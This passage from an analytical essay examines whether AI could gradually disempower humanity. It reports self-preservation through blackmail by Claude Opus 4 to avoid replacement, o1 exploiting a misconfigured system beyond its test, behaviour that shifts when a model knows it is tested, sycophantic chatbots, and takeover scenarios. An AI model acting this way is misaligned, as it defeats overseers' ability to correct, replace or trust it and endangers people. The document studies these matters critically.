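| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so their group's results are less certain. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval was narrow enough to make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

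The evidence for a loss of skill is therefore mixed, and even the Polish result would show dependence, not a loss of control. The hospitals could still stop using the software, though their patients might get worse care until the doctors recovered their skills. Stopping would be harder if a whole generation of doctors had never worked without it.

### Chatbots and personal decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that chatbots weaken people's judgement. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. Two of the researchers also worked on Kulveit's paper.

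They found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them, or made firm moral judgements about people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. The rate was substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than across all conversations.

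One in a thousand is a low rate, but it would still mean a thousand cases a day for every million daily conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that these patterns had become more common over time, perhaps because models had changed or because people had started to discuss more personal matters with them.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Companies often train their models on such ratings. Like breeders who accidentally select the wrong trait when domesticating an animal, they could produce a model that weakens its users' judgement by giving them what they like.

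Someone who sends a message exactly as Claude wrote it has let Claude make a personal decision, which is closer to a loss of control than anything in the colonoscopy studies. But they can still write the next message themselves. The study measured the potential for disempowerment in conversations, so it can't show how many people became unable to make such decisions alone.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In earlier experiments, AI had also been more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive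 debaters.

AI was also roughly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The people it talked to rated it higher on all seven methods of persuasion the researchers had listed in advance, including emotional appeals and information about what a donation would achieve. The canvassers were at some disadvantage because the study took place in writing, so they could not use their voices or faces.

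The results show that AI could give whoever directs it great influence. The researchers decided what the AI should argue for, so this isn't evidence of AI systems choosing their own causes. A listener may also have changed her mind for good reasons, such as learning what her donation would pay for. People would lose control in a stronger sense if AI could persuade them of almost anything, true or false, and nobody could hold its operators to account.

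### Who leads the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is the most direct measure of delegation at an AI company, and the delegated work shapes future AI systems. However, humans supervised Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

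A model might give too much credit to another model from the same family. If it wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people had led, the true figure for August would be about 18 per cent instead of 26. But the same bias would have produced a figure of at least 10 per cent in February, when the reported figure was below 1 per cent. Self-rating could therefore have exaggerated the rise only if the bias grew, perhaps because more of the work had become hard to attribute to either people or Claude.

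Anthropic's researchers now depend heavily on Claude, but the measure does not show that they have lost control of it. They can still choose what to study and can stop a project. The measure also does not cover how well the supervisors understand what they approve, which separates the second stage of delegation from the third.

### Whether AI advisers would warn people

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think AI could itself prevent humans from losing control. If AI systems faithfully served their users, a bank's directors, for example, could ask one what would happen if they handed over more decisions to AI. It would tell them if they were about to lose control, and they would choose something else.

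This would only require directors to want to keep their own power, not to care about humanity or cooperate with anyone. Shareholders could vote out managers who endangered their interests, and courts could deal with companies that broke the law. As in the dispute over share ownership, the critics expect that any power most people lost would go to other people.

Kulveit has replied that it matters who asks the question. Chief executives and prime ministers already serve the needs of their organisations as well as their own, often without noticing the difference. Leaders who ignore a company's need to grow or a state's need to stay strong tend not to last. Organisations also develop and deploy most AI systems, so the adviser may serve the bank before it serves the person asking.

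Even an honest AI adviser may be unable to help. Kulveit imagines one that agrees that its user is on the way to disempowerment and says that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The adviser then says it can't legally help anyone destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead. Similarly, a loan officer's adviser might correctly predict that she would lose all influence over lending to automation, but she could do little with this information except look for another job.

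A bank's directors have more power than she does, but competition limits how they can use it. Another defender of the argument imagines two teams, each made up of people and AI. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the second does the same but requires that people stay in charge. He predicts that the first team will win, and that its people will no longer be in charge by then.

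A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. The answer depends largely on how much keeping people in charge would slow the second team's growth. Suppose the teams start out equal. If it lowered the second team's annual growth rate by 1 percentage point, that team would take about 70 years to fall to half the size of the first. A reduction of 20 points would shorten this to three and a half years. A small reduction would give people decades to agree on rules that bound both teams, but with a large one, the second team might be too weak to insist on any rules by the time it understood the danger.

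Advisers might also tell people what they want to hear. Someone who doesn't want her beliefs questioned could get an adviser that respects this wish, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that many people would like such an adviser. But an AI system that can out-persuade professional canvassers could also persuade people to take a warning seriously, if its owner allowed it to. Even if only one person in a hundred followed good advice, those people might preserve some human influence, though far less than humanity has today.

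Past warnings have had mixed results. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The ozone problem involved a few chemicals that companies could replace fairly cheaply, whereas almost every business used fossil fuels. If AI became as useful to businesses as fossil fuels have been, a bank that kept its loan officers would pay the whole cost of doing so while its rivals went on automating.

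## Whether a superintelligence would neglect people it did not need

A bank that automates its lending still has human owners, who may care what happens to the towns it serves. In a superintelligent civilisation, though, AI systems might themselves decide how to use most of the land, energy and materials, and people might have nothing to offer them. The systems wouldn't necessarily neglect people. Parents look after babies who produce nothing, and farmers sometimes keep an old dog that can no longer herd sheep.

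The conclusion that a superintelligence would neglect people it did not need requires three more premises. These are that great intelligence does not automatically bring concern for people, that training fails to instil enough of it, and that human needs compete with the system's goals. Without that competition, a superintelligence with no other use for the Earth could leave people alone even if it did not care about them. If any of these premises is false, people have much less to fear from being unneeded.

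### Intelligence without concern

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could use that skill to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on an island.

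Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which each such combination is possible in at least one environment. Its counterexamples count only against the strong version. Bostrom himself suggests that an environment where others could inspect an agent's goals might improve them, because the agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would make deals with it.

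Some people hope that a superintelligence would not neglect people because it would discover that doing so is wrong. According to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), this requires that objective moral truths exist, that moral judgements can be true or false, and that accepting a moral judgement moves an agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. The true morality would also have to favour people. If it required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace people with beings that felt more pleasure.

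Even if all this were true, Bostrom argues, a system might plan very well but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

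Human cases give the orthogonality thesis some support. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* begins with examples of highly intelligent people whose ethics seem to owe little to their intelligence. But all of them had human brains and upbringings, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of mind.

Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't establish what is likely. Someone could train a guide dog to bite, but guide dogs rarely do. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human values. He wrote that before companies began training AI on enormous amounts of human writing, which might make human values easier to instil.

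### What training instils

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models. Living things have goals because they must keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. A language model takes its goals from its users' prompts and has no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. It absorbs human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen thinks an intelligence would need such values to choose its actions, because no computer could work out which of the possible consequences best served a single goal such as making paperclips.

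But a rough calculation may be enough. Most people can see that money would help with almost any plan, even though they can't calculate the best possible life. Bostrom argues that a wide range of long-term goals would similarly give a system reasons to stay in existence and keep its goals, even if it placed no value on survival itself. Knowing what people value is also different from caring about them, and a confidence trickster can do the first without the second. If Heylighen is right that language models have no goals of their own, they would treat people as their operators wished, and the dependence argument would apply again.

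Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of a model preferring x to y came as close as possible to

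Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Contradictory answers would fit this formula badly. The fit improved as models became more capable, and the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in less than 1 per cent of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model assigns to lives in different countries. They varied the number of people, N, in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life had the same utility as roughly ten American lives. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain people.

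These exchange rates are fragile. If two countries have the same a but different values of b, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, a is very small, so even a slight preference for one country produces an enormous apparent difference in the value of a life. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported later in 2025 that small changes in question format altered models' apparent cultural preferences. Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference that would not appear if the model could rate the two options as equal.

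*Utility Engineering* also reported that more capable models were generally more opposed to AI gaining power by force, but more opposed to future changes in their own preferences too. The researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. Training can evidently leave a model with preferences its developers did not choose, and developers can change some of them. The models' answers don't show that a model would sacrifice people to protect itself, let alone that a superintelligence would.

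A second experiment involved choices that AI systems might soon make for people. Walter Laurito and colleagues, including Kulveit, reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models tended to prefer products, scientific papers and films described by another language model. Human judges showed a weaker preference or none. If employers used such models to sort job applications, an applicant who wrote her own might lose out even though nobody wished her harm. She could avoid this by paying for an AI system to write it, so the experiment is better evidence of a possible disadvantage for people who don't use AI than of a preference for machines over humans.

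OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a report on the company's own tests of the model, describes a test in which the model had to break into another program and retrieve a secret. A fault in the test stopped the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that displayed the secret. The model was clearly persistent, but the test did not involve a choice between its task and a person's interests.

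In a fictional scenario described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model learned from a company's emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails suggested that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little alternative to blackmail except accepting replacement. Four months later, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported almost no behaviour of this kind. But that model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and it behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising this.

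These results suggest that developers can correct faults they find, at least while they can still retrain the model. A future superintelligence might behave well in tests because it cares about people or because it knows that bad behaviour would lead to retraining. People might not find out which until they could no longer retrain it.

### Chickens, dogs and wild animals

People often predict how a superintelligence would treat humans by looking at how humans treat animals. The comparison is useful because humans are the only species to have gained so much power over others, but it supports several different predictions.

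People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. Most are chickens, many from breeds that grow so fast that their legs can barely support them. People treat these animals this way because they need, or at least want, their meat. Factory farms are therefore a poor guide to what happens to creatures nobody needs, though they do show that animals people use can be worse off than animals people ignore.

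Pets are a better example of care without need. A dog that no longer guards anything may still get good food and expensive surgery. But people choose which animals to keep and breed them to suit human tastes. They bred pugs to have flat faces, and many pugs struggle to breathe as a result.

People a superintelligence did not need might have most in common with wild animals, which usually suffer because humans want their land. By weight, wild mammals make up about 4 per cent of the world's mammals, while livestock make up about 60 per cent. But humans also protect roughly a sixth of the world's land, and in 2019 they spent around $130 billion on conservation, or about 0.15 per cent of the world's output. Much of that money preserves species and landscapes, which can involve killing individual animals, as when park rangers shoot goats to save a rare plant.

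Humans' treatment of animals shows that a powerful species can be indifferent, cruel and kind at the same time, and that its kindness often depends on what it finds appealing. It doesn't show how common each attitude would be among AI systems. Human sympathy for animals may be a by-product of caring for children, and AI systems have no children. But humans design AI systems, train them to be helpful and explain to them in words what they want, and no animal ever did this with humans.

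### The price of a little sunlight

Even slight concern might be enough if sparing people cost very little. By the time sunlight has travelled a distance d from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². It therefore receives

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system offers so much more.

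In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagined AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce the sunlight they collected by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich, and that a superintelligence likewise would not give up anything, however small, for a goal it did not have.

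Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or 0.06 per cent of his fortune. That is over a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth. But he chose the causes himself, which supports Yudkowsky's point that the giver's wishes matter more than his wealth. Another commenter replied that people would only be asking to keep something they already had, which seems a more reasonable request. But such requests would be very common if every earlier generation of AI systems asked for a planet of its own, and a billion claims, each for a billionth of the Sun's output, would use all of it.

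Keeping people alive could take much less energy than preserving the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. The table compares several levels of provision with the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

| Provision | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
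| Twenty times humanity's present energy use | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Light to grow everyone's food, if crops turn 1 per cent of it into food | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The energy that human bodies use | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If a superintelligence gave people a trillionth of the Sun's output, they would have far more energy than they use today, but they might have to rely on artificial light. Preserving the Earth's natural daylight would take about 450 times as much energy.

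### Soares and Christiano on tiny amounts of kindness

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered an AI that was completely indifferent to people in *But why would the AI kill us?* Such an AI could take both the Earth and the Sun, since it would gain from taking anything worth more than the resources needed to collect it. If it enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build a rival, and Soares thinks killing them might be easier than watching them forever. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that people would tend to die as a side effect of an AI using the world's resources for its own ends.

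Some of these motives are weaker than others. Burning every living thing on Earth would release only about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day or two. Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, argued that a superintelligent civilisation could guard against rivals by assigning several superintelligent police to each person, and that this would not take much energy compared with what people's bodies use.

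Christiano objected that Soares had left out the most important question, which is whether an AI would care at all if people survived. If killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, and even on honouring gods they don't believe in.

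Christiano estimates that humanity devotes more than a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they have at least this much kindness. He therefore doubts that anyone can be confident that AI systems would have a million times less kindness than humans. Minds with many different preferences would also have many chances to acquire a small preference for kindness, which would rarely be a disadvantage because it would use almost no resources.

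Soares doubts that humans have the right kind of kindness. If people met a young alien civilisation, he thinks, they would want to teach the aliens friendship, and might change them in the process, rather than simply help them get what they wanted. A superintelligence with a little concern for humans might similarly spend all the resources it set aside for them on altered humans that it liked better. Christiano replied that people who try to help others usually stop and try something else if the others hate the result. This persuaded Soares to take more seriously the possibility that an AI would change existing people instead of killing them.

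One argument against expecting AI to be kind did impress Christiano. Evolution largely shaped human feelings while people were still fairly unintelligent, whereas companies keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness were a disadvantage during training, a clever enough system might lose it. But companies reward AI systems for being kind to people, or at least for seeming kind, whereas evolution never rewarded humans for being kind to cows.

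Christiano has the better case against near-certainty. A single example of a kind intelligent species is limited evidence, but arguments about minds that nobody has built cannot easily justify a probability close to zero. He still thinks that an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, mainly through conflict and rapid industrialisation.

### Sparing people and giving them good lives

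In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They think even this would probably turn out badly. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people forever to the moral standards of the 2020s, or count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that far outnumber people.

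They also argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might make similar improvements to them. Unlike mosquitoes, people could tell a superintelligence that they objected. It would presumably listen if it cared about what they wanted, but it might not if it cared only about having humans around.

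*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues, more hopefully, that if a superintelligence decided to keep humanity at all, it would have no reason to do so badly, and could look after people as well as the resources it set aside for them allowed. This seems right if the system wanted people to flourish. If it kept a few thousand of them only to study human history, it would use the same skill to keep them suitable for study, whether or not they lived well.

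An AI might care enough about people to avoid killing them but too little to give them good lives, or it might care a great deal in a way they hated. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to care too little even to spare them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare building superintelligence soon to drinking poison. An unprecedented cure might save the patient but leave him paralysed. The examples in their supplements show that many kinds of concern would go wrong, but not how likely each kind is, which depends on what training produces.

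### When people are still expensive

The sunlight calculation applies to a civilisation that can enclose the Sun. Much earlier, people would take up a far larger share of its resources. Suppose AI systems at first used as much energy as humanity does now, and their use then doubled repeatedly while humanity's stayed the same. After ten doublings, people would still use about a thousandth as much energy as the AI systems. After 13, they would use about one 8,000th as much, and the AI systems would need almost as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The fraction would fall to a billionth only after about 30 doublings, when most of the energy would have to come from space.

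An AI willing to spend only a billionth of its energy on people could therefore let them die before it left the Earth. It might also harm them by accident. If the new energy came from nuclear power, six doublings would add about 1 per cent to the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun. This would warm the planet more than half as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable might delay an AI civilisation by about a month. A month hardly matters to a civilisation with billions of years in which to use the rest of the universe, but it could matter a great deal to one of several competing systems. A system that waited a month would be about 6 per cent smaller than its rivals if their economies doubled every year, and half their size if they doubled every month.

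Competition could also favour systems that spent less on people. Two AI economies of equal size might each grow at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year if they reinvested everything. If one spent a tenth of its output on people and the other spent nothing, the first would be half the size of the second after about seven years. If it spent only a billionth, that would take nearly 700 million years. Similarly, natural selection removes an unneeded organ much faster if the organ uses a lot of energy.

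People would have the most influence early on, while AI systems still needed them. The most dangerous time might come after AI systems stopped needing people but before people became cheap to support. During that period, rising land and energy prices could hurt people even if the AI systems did not want to get rid of them.

### Alignment and parental care

The most direct way to avoid neglect would be to build AI systems that value people whether or not they are useful. That concern would have to cover everyone, because an AI system can be aligned with a company or a dictator and still neglect everyone else. It would also have to survive as AI systems designed their successors. If each generation had a 99.9 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance that it survived a thousand generations would be only 37 per cent. However, a system that cared about people would have good reason to make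 sure its successors did too, because successors that didn't would undo its work.

Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer whose forecast Korinek and Suh used for their scenarios, suggested in August 2025 that developers should try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He pointed out that a baby can influence its far more intelligent mother because evolution has made her care about it. He saw this as the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The example also fits the problem of neglect unusually well, since mothers care for babies who do no work in return.

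Hinton acknowledged he did not know how to build such an instinct. Parental care evolved over millions of generations because parents who neglected their young left fewer descendants, but an AI system's success does not depend on human survival in a similar way. Parents also make decisions for their children and expect them to grow up, whereas people might remain dependent on a superintelligence indefinitely. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. The two aims may be compatible, but a machine could easily care for adults as if they were babies and so deny them dignity and agency.

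### Trade, law and usefulness

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems trade and own property, which would give the systems a reason to stay at peace with people that doesn't depend on affection. An AI system would find it hard to trust a bare promise not to switch it off, because people might break the promise as soon as they felt threatened.

Suppose an AI system gains g a year from trading with people and values gains less the longer it must wait for them, at a rate r. Trade that lasted forever would then be worth g/r. If it could instead seize resources worth V through a conflict that cost it C, it would prefer peace as long as

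g/r > V − C

For example, if trade brings in 5 a year and r is 5 per cent, trade is worth 100. Seizing resources worth 130 at a cost of 50 would bring in 80, so the AI would prefer trade. If people became less useful and the annual gain fell to 3, trade would be worth 60 and the AI would prefer conflict. It would also prefer conflict if trade were still worth 100 but it had become powerful enough to win at a cost of 20, because seizing the resources would then bring in 110. Both changes would probably happen if a superintelligence outgrew its need for people.

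Reputation might still protect people, much as shared law would in Hanson's argument. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI that killed its creators would look untrustworthy to other powerful AI systems. It might, but those systems might also distinguish between betraying an equal and ignoring a creature too weak to bargain. People make a similar distinction when they don't treat eating beef as a sign that someone will default on a mortgage.

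The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), questions whether people would become useless. He says people are already building power stations, mining rare minerals and making chips for AI, and doing it cheaply. He also thinks AI would have little reason to fight over a wet planet when it could expand into space.

People work for AI today because machines can't yet do all of these jobs, so Stock's examples are weak evidence about a time when they can. Whether people are cheap also depends on what it costs to replace them. It is also doubtful that AI would leave Earth for space. Space has plenty of sunlight and room, but computers there can lose heat only by radiating it away, which makes them harder to cool than on Earth. The first AI systems will also already be on Earth, along with the factories and power lines they need.

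Stock describes how people's usefulness might end, although he doesn't consider this outcome likely. AI would spend a century helping people automate their factories, homes, transport and food supply, and robots would learn to do everything people now do. By then people would have forgotten how to live without AI. He estimates that if AI then switched itself off, 95 per cent of people would be dead within months. AI could restart afterwards with its machines almost undamaged.

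## Whether a minor place for humans would be a bad outcome

Suppose a superintelligence did care about people. It gives everyone 200 healthy years, a good home and nearly anything else they want. It also decides which laws apply, what gets built and what happens beyond the Earth. People can tell it what they think, and it often listens, but it doesn't need their consent and they can't remove it. Whether such kindness would be enough is a separate question from whether to expect it.

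*Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, an article in the Czech weekly Respekt, describes a similar bargain for Americans. If they press a red button, China will move so far ahead that Americans will barely understand what is happening there. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and long, comfortable lives, but they can never undo the decision. Many Americans would refuse because they distrust China's government, so a better test would involve a country they trusted completely. Anyone who still refused must think that control is worth something even to people who are safe.

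### Purpose without usefulness

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do once technology had solved every practical problem. Under what he calls shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs and people fill their time with hobbies, sport and family. Under deep redundancy, much of that loses its point as well. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study Italian if a device can put the language straight into their brain. A machine might even bring up a child better than a parent could.

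Bostrom thinks human life could still be very good. People could feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do. Golfers don't need the ball to be in the hole, but they choose that goal and accept that carrying the ball there by hand wouldn't count. Other people can also give us purposes. If your sister wants you to sing at her wedding, a machine that sings better can't do it for you.

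There is some evidence that being useless hurts less when nobody expects you to be useful. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no work. They could now call themselves retired instead of jobless. But most of these retirees had worked before, and they lived in a country that humans still ran.

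People would lose some of their purposes. A woman who campaigns against factory farming wants the animals spared, and she may also want to have helped. If the superintelligence spared them without her, she would miss only the satisfaction of helping. But if it decided to keep the farms, she could do nothing about it for the rest of her 200-year life.

### A catastrophe in comfort

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* helps explain why Kulveit and colleagues would call even this comfortable society an existential catastrophe. Ord defines humanity's potential as the set of futures still open to it. If a superintelligence took permanent control, people could no longer choose among those futures. On this view, most of the loss would fall on later generations, who might have wanted something nobody alive today has thought of.

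The best reason to keep the choice open is that people's present values probably contain serious mistakes. If a guardian had taken charge in 1700 and enforced the morality of the day, slavery might still be legal.

Some people argue from moral progress that humans should give up control. They say that just as we are glad medieval people could not lock in their values forever, our artificial successors will be glad that we could not lock in ours. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this is an optical illusion. Anyone who measures progress by closeness to their own views will find that history has improved up to the present, but further change will move away from those views and so look like decline. He thinks people should want to preserve their values at some abstract level, which could include a wish to keep learning.

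His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that this depends on there being no moral facts independent of what people think. If such facts exist, permanently adopting medieval morality would have been a mistake, just as permanently adopting medieval astronomy would have been. Duvenaud accepted this, but said it makes little practical difference, because AI systems shaped by competition would by default care about growth, not moral truth. Either way, a society that can revise its values has an advantage over one that can't, if those revising them care about getting them right.

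Another argument does not depend on mistakes. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. By this standard, a slave with a kind master is unfree, and so is everyone under the superintelligence. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how AI could concentrate power, takes a similar position in *These Parchment Barriers*, writing that no amount of discovery or growth would be worth the loss of individual autonomy in the long run.

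If a superintelligence could cure a child's leukaemia and no human government could, her parents might gladly give up their votes. Most people also have very little control to lose. A farmer in a country of 100 million has no noticeable effect on its wars or interest rates, and under the superintelligence he might have more say over his own day than he has now. He would lose his membership of a group that can change its rulers, and it is hard to say how much that is worth to him apart from the protection it gives.

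### Guardians that people cannot dismiss

If control matters mainly because it protects people, a benevolent guardian could be acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a news report that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors". Most Labradors have good lives, but their owners decide what they eat, whether they have puppies and when a vet should put them down.

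Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, was a popular guardian who gave up absolute power in the 2000s, although many of his subjects asked him not to. He argued that a country should not rely on birth for good rulers, because a later king might be bad. In the early 1990s, however, his government had driven out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, perhaps a sixth of the population, and the subjects who wanted him to keep his power were mostly those he had treated well.

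The ability to recover from bad rule can matter more than how rarely it happens. Suppose a democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under bad rule, and a 5 per cent chance each year of escaping from it. In the long run it is badly governed one-sixth of the time. A guardian that nobody can remove is ten times more reliable, with only a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning bad, but once it does so it stays bad. The probability that it has turned bad after t years is

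1 − e^(−0.001t)

which reaches one-sixth after about 180 years and one-half after about 690. For anyone who expects a civilisation to last thousands of years, the democracy is the safer choice. A guardian would have to be almost perfectly stable to be better, and people would have to know this before they gave it power.

In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill objected even to a perfect despot, because he thought people who never had to decide anything about their common affairs would stop thinking about them and become passive and narrow. A superintelligence could partly avoid this by leaving people in charge of their schools, towns and festivals, and stepping in only to prevent disasters. Many people would probably find that an improvement on their present governments. But the superintelligence could take back these powers at any time.

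### Handing over to better rulers

Some people see AI government as a gain. In *Against Against Handover*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this view handoverism and distinguishes it from successionism. Successionists think AI should replace people even at people's expense, whereas handoverists think people should put their own interests first and that AI systems in positions of power might serve those interests best. Alexander regards the state as a provider of services such as public order and redistribution. If robots that collected rubbish more safely should replace dustmen, he sees no reason why robots that made better laws should not replace legislators.

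Alexander also argues that the alternative to AI control may be control by very few people. Once machines have replaced the soldiers who might refuse orders, whoever commands the machines could seize power. Requiring several officials to agree would only allow those officials to seize it together. He proposes making the machines themselves loyal to democracy.

He calls this "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, who founded modern Turkey. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of his republic. The precedent is not reassuring, because army officers overthrew an elected government in 1960 and hanged the prime minister the following year.

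Alexander then imagines an election in which one candidate is an AI system that can't lie, has no wants of its own and agrees with the voter more than any rival does. He asks why anyone would vote against it. A critic of Kulveit's paper similarly argues that it would be wrong not to hand control to AI that was more competent and better motivated than people. Under human rule, nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. If an AI government would save them, anyone who prefers human government has to explain why keeping it justifies letting them die. One possible answer is that people could take an AI system's advice on child health without letting it rule.

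Under most of these arrangements, a superintelligence would still sometimes need people's consent. An elected AI president, for example, could lose the next election. Alexander also suggests giving each citizen a personal AI delegate to negotiate laws, which the citizen could overrule. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026), Alexander seems to prefer a stronger version, in which people become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is fully aligned.

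Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects government by AI on principle. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that the case against autocracy applies to it word for word. Autocrats have claimed for thousands of years that they decide faster and better than democracies, and he thinks that even if this is true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process would have started with the question of whether to build such AI at all, and that nobody ever voted on this.

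A referendum could give an AI government legitimacy at the start, but if the handover were permanent, voters in 2040 would be deciding for people born in 2140. Thomas Paine argued against hereditary monarchy in 1791 on the same grounds, saying that no generation has the right to bind all later ones. A handover that each generation could reverse would meet his objection, but it would leave people with the final say.

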